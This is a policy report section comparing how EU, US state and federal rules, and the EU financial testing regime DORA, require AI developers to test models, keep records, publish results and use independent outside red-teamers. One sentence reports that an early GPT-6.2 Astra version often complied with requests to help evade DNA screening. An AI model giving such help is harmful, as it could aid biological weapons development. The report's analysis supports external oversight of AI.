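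Evaluators have begun to set their own minimum terms. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a new standard, AEF-1, which sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The requirement is sensible, but they note that AEF-1 doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. A developer and a tester could both accept the standard and still disagree about whether access through a chat window is sufficient.

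A standard for evaluators can't force a developer to give them access to its systems. The standard is more useful if evaluators refuse work that doesn't meet it, or at least disclose where the work falls short. A company that rejects one tester's conditions will then have trouble finding another who will accept less.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has published a voluntary best-practice document that describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. According to Anthropic, the leading developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, though a company could keep that pledge and still give them very little access.

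### Testing without permission

Researchers who have no agreement with the company have the most freedom to publish, but they may face legal trouble for the testing itself. Longpre and Appel explain that companies' terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that these bans, read broadly, could cover ordinary safety research.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a bank's chatbot gives different loan advice to people with foreign-sounding names. She writes a program that sends it 5,000 questions, changing only the name. The program collects data automatically, so the bank could accuse her of breaking its terms, even if she didn't attack anything or harm anyone. She might win in court, but a threatening letter alone could make her university stop the project.

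Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, a public promise not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith. A company would publish its testing rules and keep the promise unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken those rules. Their proposal includes legal wording that developers can adopt.

The promise would need to cover more than security flaws, or it would exclude the biased loan advice. Longpre and Appel name no developer that has adopted their full proposal, so the researcher would have to check the bank's current policy and probably the model supplier's. A safe harbour also wouldn't give her access beyond the public product.

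### What a public report should disclose

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, recommends as much transparency as possible by default, including enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. OpenAI's guide to third-party evaluations adds that a report should state what claim the test was designed to support. To judge the testers' independence, readers also need to know:

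- who selected the testers and set the scope, and what the developer excluded
- which versions, internals, documents and logs the testers could use, and which requests the developer refused
- how many hours the testers worked, and how long before release they got access
- who paid them, what they received free, how much of their income comes from the developer, and any shares or close personal ties
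- whether the developer could see their methods
- whether the developer could edit, redact or block the report, whether it did so, and whether any conclusion depends on missing evidence.

The emergency doctor who tested the travel insurer's assistant could disclose most of this in a short paragraph: "The insurer chose me, paid me £6,000 and asked me to test medical emergencies only. I have no other ties to it. I used the finished assistant for 30 hours over two weeks, ending five days before launch. Staff could read my conversations. The insurer refused my request for records of real emergency calls. It could correct facts in this report but not change my conclusions, and it removed one phone number."

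The doctor was free to criticise the assistant, but she had to guess how frightened customers describe their symptoms.

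## What laws require about documentation and choice of tester

The laws that deal most directly with red-teaming bind the companies that train the largest AI models, not the many businesses that build products on them, so they would not have required the travel insurer to hire an emergency doctor or publish her report. These laws can require a developer to test a model, keep records of the tests, publish something about them, or use outside testers, and a developer can have one of these duties without the others. For example, a developer that only has to publish can run one weak test and describe it honestly, and one that only has to test can delete the logs afterwards.

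### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the EU market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

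Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify who should attack the model. Recital 114, part of the law's explanatory introduction, refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. A provider can therefore comply using only its own staff.

For models with systemic risk, the documentation that Annex XI requires from the provider includes the evaluation strategy, the results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying the model's limitations. Where applicable, it also includes a detailed description of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office (the European Commission's AI supervisor) or national authorities on request.

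Annex XI requires less than the record described earlier. It doesn't mention failed attempts, the testers' exact instructions or untested areas, so a provider could describe its red team's methods at length and leave all of these out. The public has no right to see the documentation. Businesses that build on the model receive a separate set of documents, which doesn't have to cover adversarial testing. A hospital choosing a model for its chatbot therefore can't rely on the act to learn what the testers tried.

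The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement, including requests for information and model access, starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act doesn't require outside testers, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) usually does. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Providers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while others must show this another way.

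The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendices. Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal measurements, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Such access goes well beyond the public chat window that many outside testers have to use.

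A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two situations, one of which is when it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. This exception seems fair for a small developer, but it will be harder to justify for a large one as more evaluators enter the market.

The other exception applies when the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already gone through the full process. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. The exception spares developers from repeating a long evaluation after every minor update, but it could also let a dangerous change through. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra was far more likely than comparable earlier models to comply with requests for help evading DNA screening, and two models could differ this much and still score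 similarly on a test of biological knowledge.

Signatories to the code report to the AI Office on each model. They must include any available reports from outside evaluators or, if they had no outside evaluators, explain which exception applied. The code requires them to publish a summarised report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries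 of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

A system card can include all of this, but the law doesn't require outside involvement. A developer whose own staff did all the testing can comply by saying so. A developer that does use outside testers doesn't have to state how long they had, who paid them or whether it edited their report. The emergency doctor's short paragraph about her work for the travel insurer would be more informative than the legal minimum.

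Developers can redact their public documents to remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions and give reasons for them where possible. They must also keep the redacted information for five years, but this requirement doesn't necessarily cover the logs behind the documents. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their frontier models internally.

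A developer must follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. If a company promises in its framework that outsiders will red-team every new model for biological risks, it breaks the law by skipping that testing. However, the company can make a vaguer promise to begin with, or change its framework and publish a justification within 30 days. A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any large frontier developer.

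The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes a draft of the bill that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, leaving time for an audit industry to grow. The enacted section does not require these audits.

In September 2026 California passed a voluntary alternative, SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. These laws may make it easier to find a credible assessor, but no developer has to use one.

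New York lawmakers replaced most of the RAISE Act's text after passing it. The original version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

The bill's rule would have been demanding, because it required enough documentation for a second team of human red-teamers to follow the same procedure, even though they might still have got different results. A few words about the testers' instructions, such as those in the GPT-6 Astra system card, would not have been enough.

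New York's duty to keep replicable test records never took effect. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the earlier article with one that closely follows California's and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new version requires public summaries of risk assessments, their results and third-party involvement, but no replicable test records. The only information developers must keep is what they redact from published documents, which they must retain for five years.

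The amendment also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting or publication rules, which could restore part of the lost duty.

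Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, has only its own staff test it, and releases it in February 2027. The AI Act requires the company to document the testing. California and New York require it to publish summaries and disclose that no third-party evaluators took part. If the company had used 5 × 10^25 operations instead, it would still have to document the testing under the AI Act, but neither state would count the model as a frontier model, however dangerous its abilities were.

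### Illinois and its annual audit

In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adds an important audit requirement. From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. The law takes effect a year earlier, but the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028.

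This audit doesn't have to include red-teaming, so a developer that followed its framework could pass with a dangerous model.

The conditions for auditors are much more specific than California's rules on outside evaluators. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But an auditor may earn most of its income from one developer. The audit report must describe the methods, list the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest.

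Auditors can see unredacted versions of published documents and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may restrict note-taking or require auditors to read sensitive files on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, send the redacted copy to the state, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Failing to have the audit done is one such violation.

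### Federal rules, past and proposed

A 2023 executive order once required companies building the most powerful models to give the US federal government the results of relevant red-team tests and describe what they had done in response. The interim threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Until NIST finished its guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

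The order didn't require outside testers or public reports. A company that had done no relevant red-teaming would have had few results to send during that interim period. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting reports every quarter, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting duty ended with the order, and the voluntary testing agreements with CAISI don't replace it.

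The Trump administration has since opposed state AI laws. An executive order signed on December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law, so an agency would need to win in court or Congress would have to act.

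Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the state rules still stand. If Congress overrode them without replacing them, developers would no longer have to disclose outsiders' involvement under any of these US laws.

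### How the EU tests its financial firms

The EU has much more precise rules on testers in financial cybersecurity. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. At least once a year, most of these firms must test the computer systems that support their important work. Internal staff can run these tests if they are independent and the firm prevents conflicts of interest.

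Authorities also select some firms for a tougher exercise called threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. The testers attack the live systems the firm uses for critical work, imitating the attackers most likely to target it. They must be reputable, have specific expertise, hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct, and have professional insurance. They also need independent assurance that they properly manage the risks of the test, including those to the firm's confidential information.

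If an authority selects the travel insurer for a test and the insurer wants to use its own security staff, the insurer needs the authority's approval. The authority must also check that the team has enough resources and that the insurer has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and running the test. The threat intelligence, meaning research on likely attackers and their methods, must come from an outside provider.

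The insurer must then use external testers for every third test. If its employees run the tests in 2027 and 2030, external testers must run the one in 2033. At the normal frequency, this could mean only one external test every nine years, although the authority can require more frequent tests.

The rule is stricter for large banks. Those classed as "significant" under EU banking law, for example because they have more than €30 billion in assets, must always use external testers. The failure of such a bank could damage the wider economy, so a mistake by its own testers could harm far more people.

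After the test, the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings, its plan for fixing the problems, and documents showing that it followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation, a formal confirmation that the test met the requirements. Authorities in other EU countries can recognise it, so that an international firm doesn't have to repeat the test in each country. The attestation doesn't certify that the systems are secure, and the firm doesn't have to publish the results.

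### Which rule imposes which duty

The table shows the position in December 2026. For DORA, it covers only threat-led penetration testing.

| Rule | Must test | Must keep records | Must publish | Must use outsiders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, for authorities on request | No | No | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, with reports to the AI Office | Summary, only if needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes, with two exceptions | Voluntary; binds only signatories |
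| California SB 53 | Only as its framework promises | Redacted information, 5 years | Framework, risk summaries and outsiders' involvement | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Only as its framework promises | Redacted information, 5 years | Framework, risk summaries and outsiders' involvement | No | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois act | Only as its framework promises | Redacted information, 5 years; full audit report, longer | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | For the audit, not for red-teaming | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |
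| 2023 US executive order | No general duty | Results reported to the government | No | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| DORA | Yes, if selected | Yes, with a summary to the authority | No | Every third test; always for significant banks | In force |

A developer that sells in both Europe and the United States has to meet both sets of duties. For example, it might prepare full test documentation for the AI Office and publish only a short summary for California. An American customer would then see much less about the same tests than a European regulator would.

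### What would carry over from DORA to AI models

DORA's rule on outside threat intelligence would suit AI well. An outside group could decide which users and dangers to cover, and the developer's own team could carry out the attacks. The test would still draw on employees' knowledge of the system, but they would not have sole control over its scope.

Regulators could also copy the checks on internal testers. At present, a developer can say its red team is independent without outside confirmation. An authority could make that claim more credible by examining the team's budget and reporting line. But it would need staff who understand AI testing, and it would have to avoid simply approving whatever the developer sent.

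The three-year cycle wouldn't work for companies that release several models a year. A rule based on releases would be better, but requiring external testers for every third release could still leave the most dangerous one to internal testers. Suppose a developer releases two minor updates and then a model that is much better at biology. If external testers had tested the first update, they wouldn't be required again until the release after the new model. The rule should also require external testers whenever a model is much more capable than its predecessor.

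An attestation would have to name the exact model version and safeguards, and would need renewal after a major change. Mutual recognition would still be valuable. If California accepted an EU attestation, outside testers could look for new flaws instead of repeating the same tests for another regulator.

DORA's testing of live systems is harder to copy for AI. A bank's systems are already in use, and DORA's tests show how well they withstand a realistic attack. Most testing of a new AI model for dangerous abilities has to happen before release, because the public can use those abilities once the model is live. A bank can also list its critical functions, such as making payments, and count a test attack as successful if it gets into one of them. A general-purpose model has no complete list of functions, and many of its failures, such as bad medical advice, don't involve breaking in.

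DORA's stricter rule for large banks also depends on a link between a company's size and the harm it can do, and that link is weaker for AI. A bank with few assets can do only limited damage to the financial system, but a small company could release a model that helps people make biological weapons. If lawmakers wanted to require external testers for the most dangerous models, a threshold based on the models' tested abilities would be more useful than one based on revenue.
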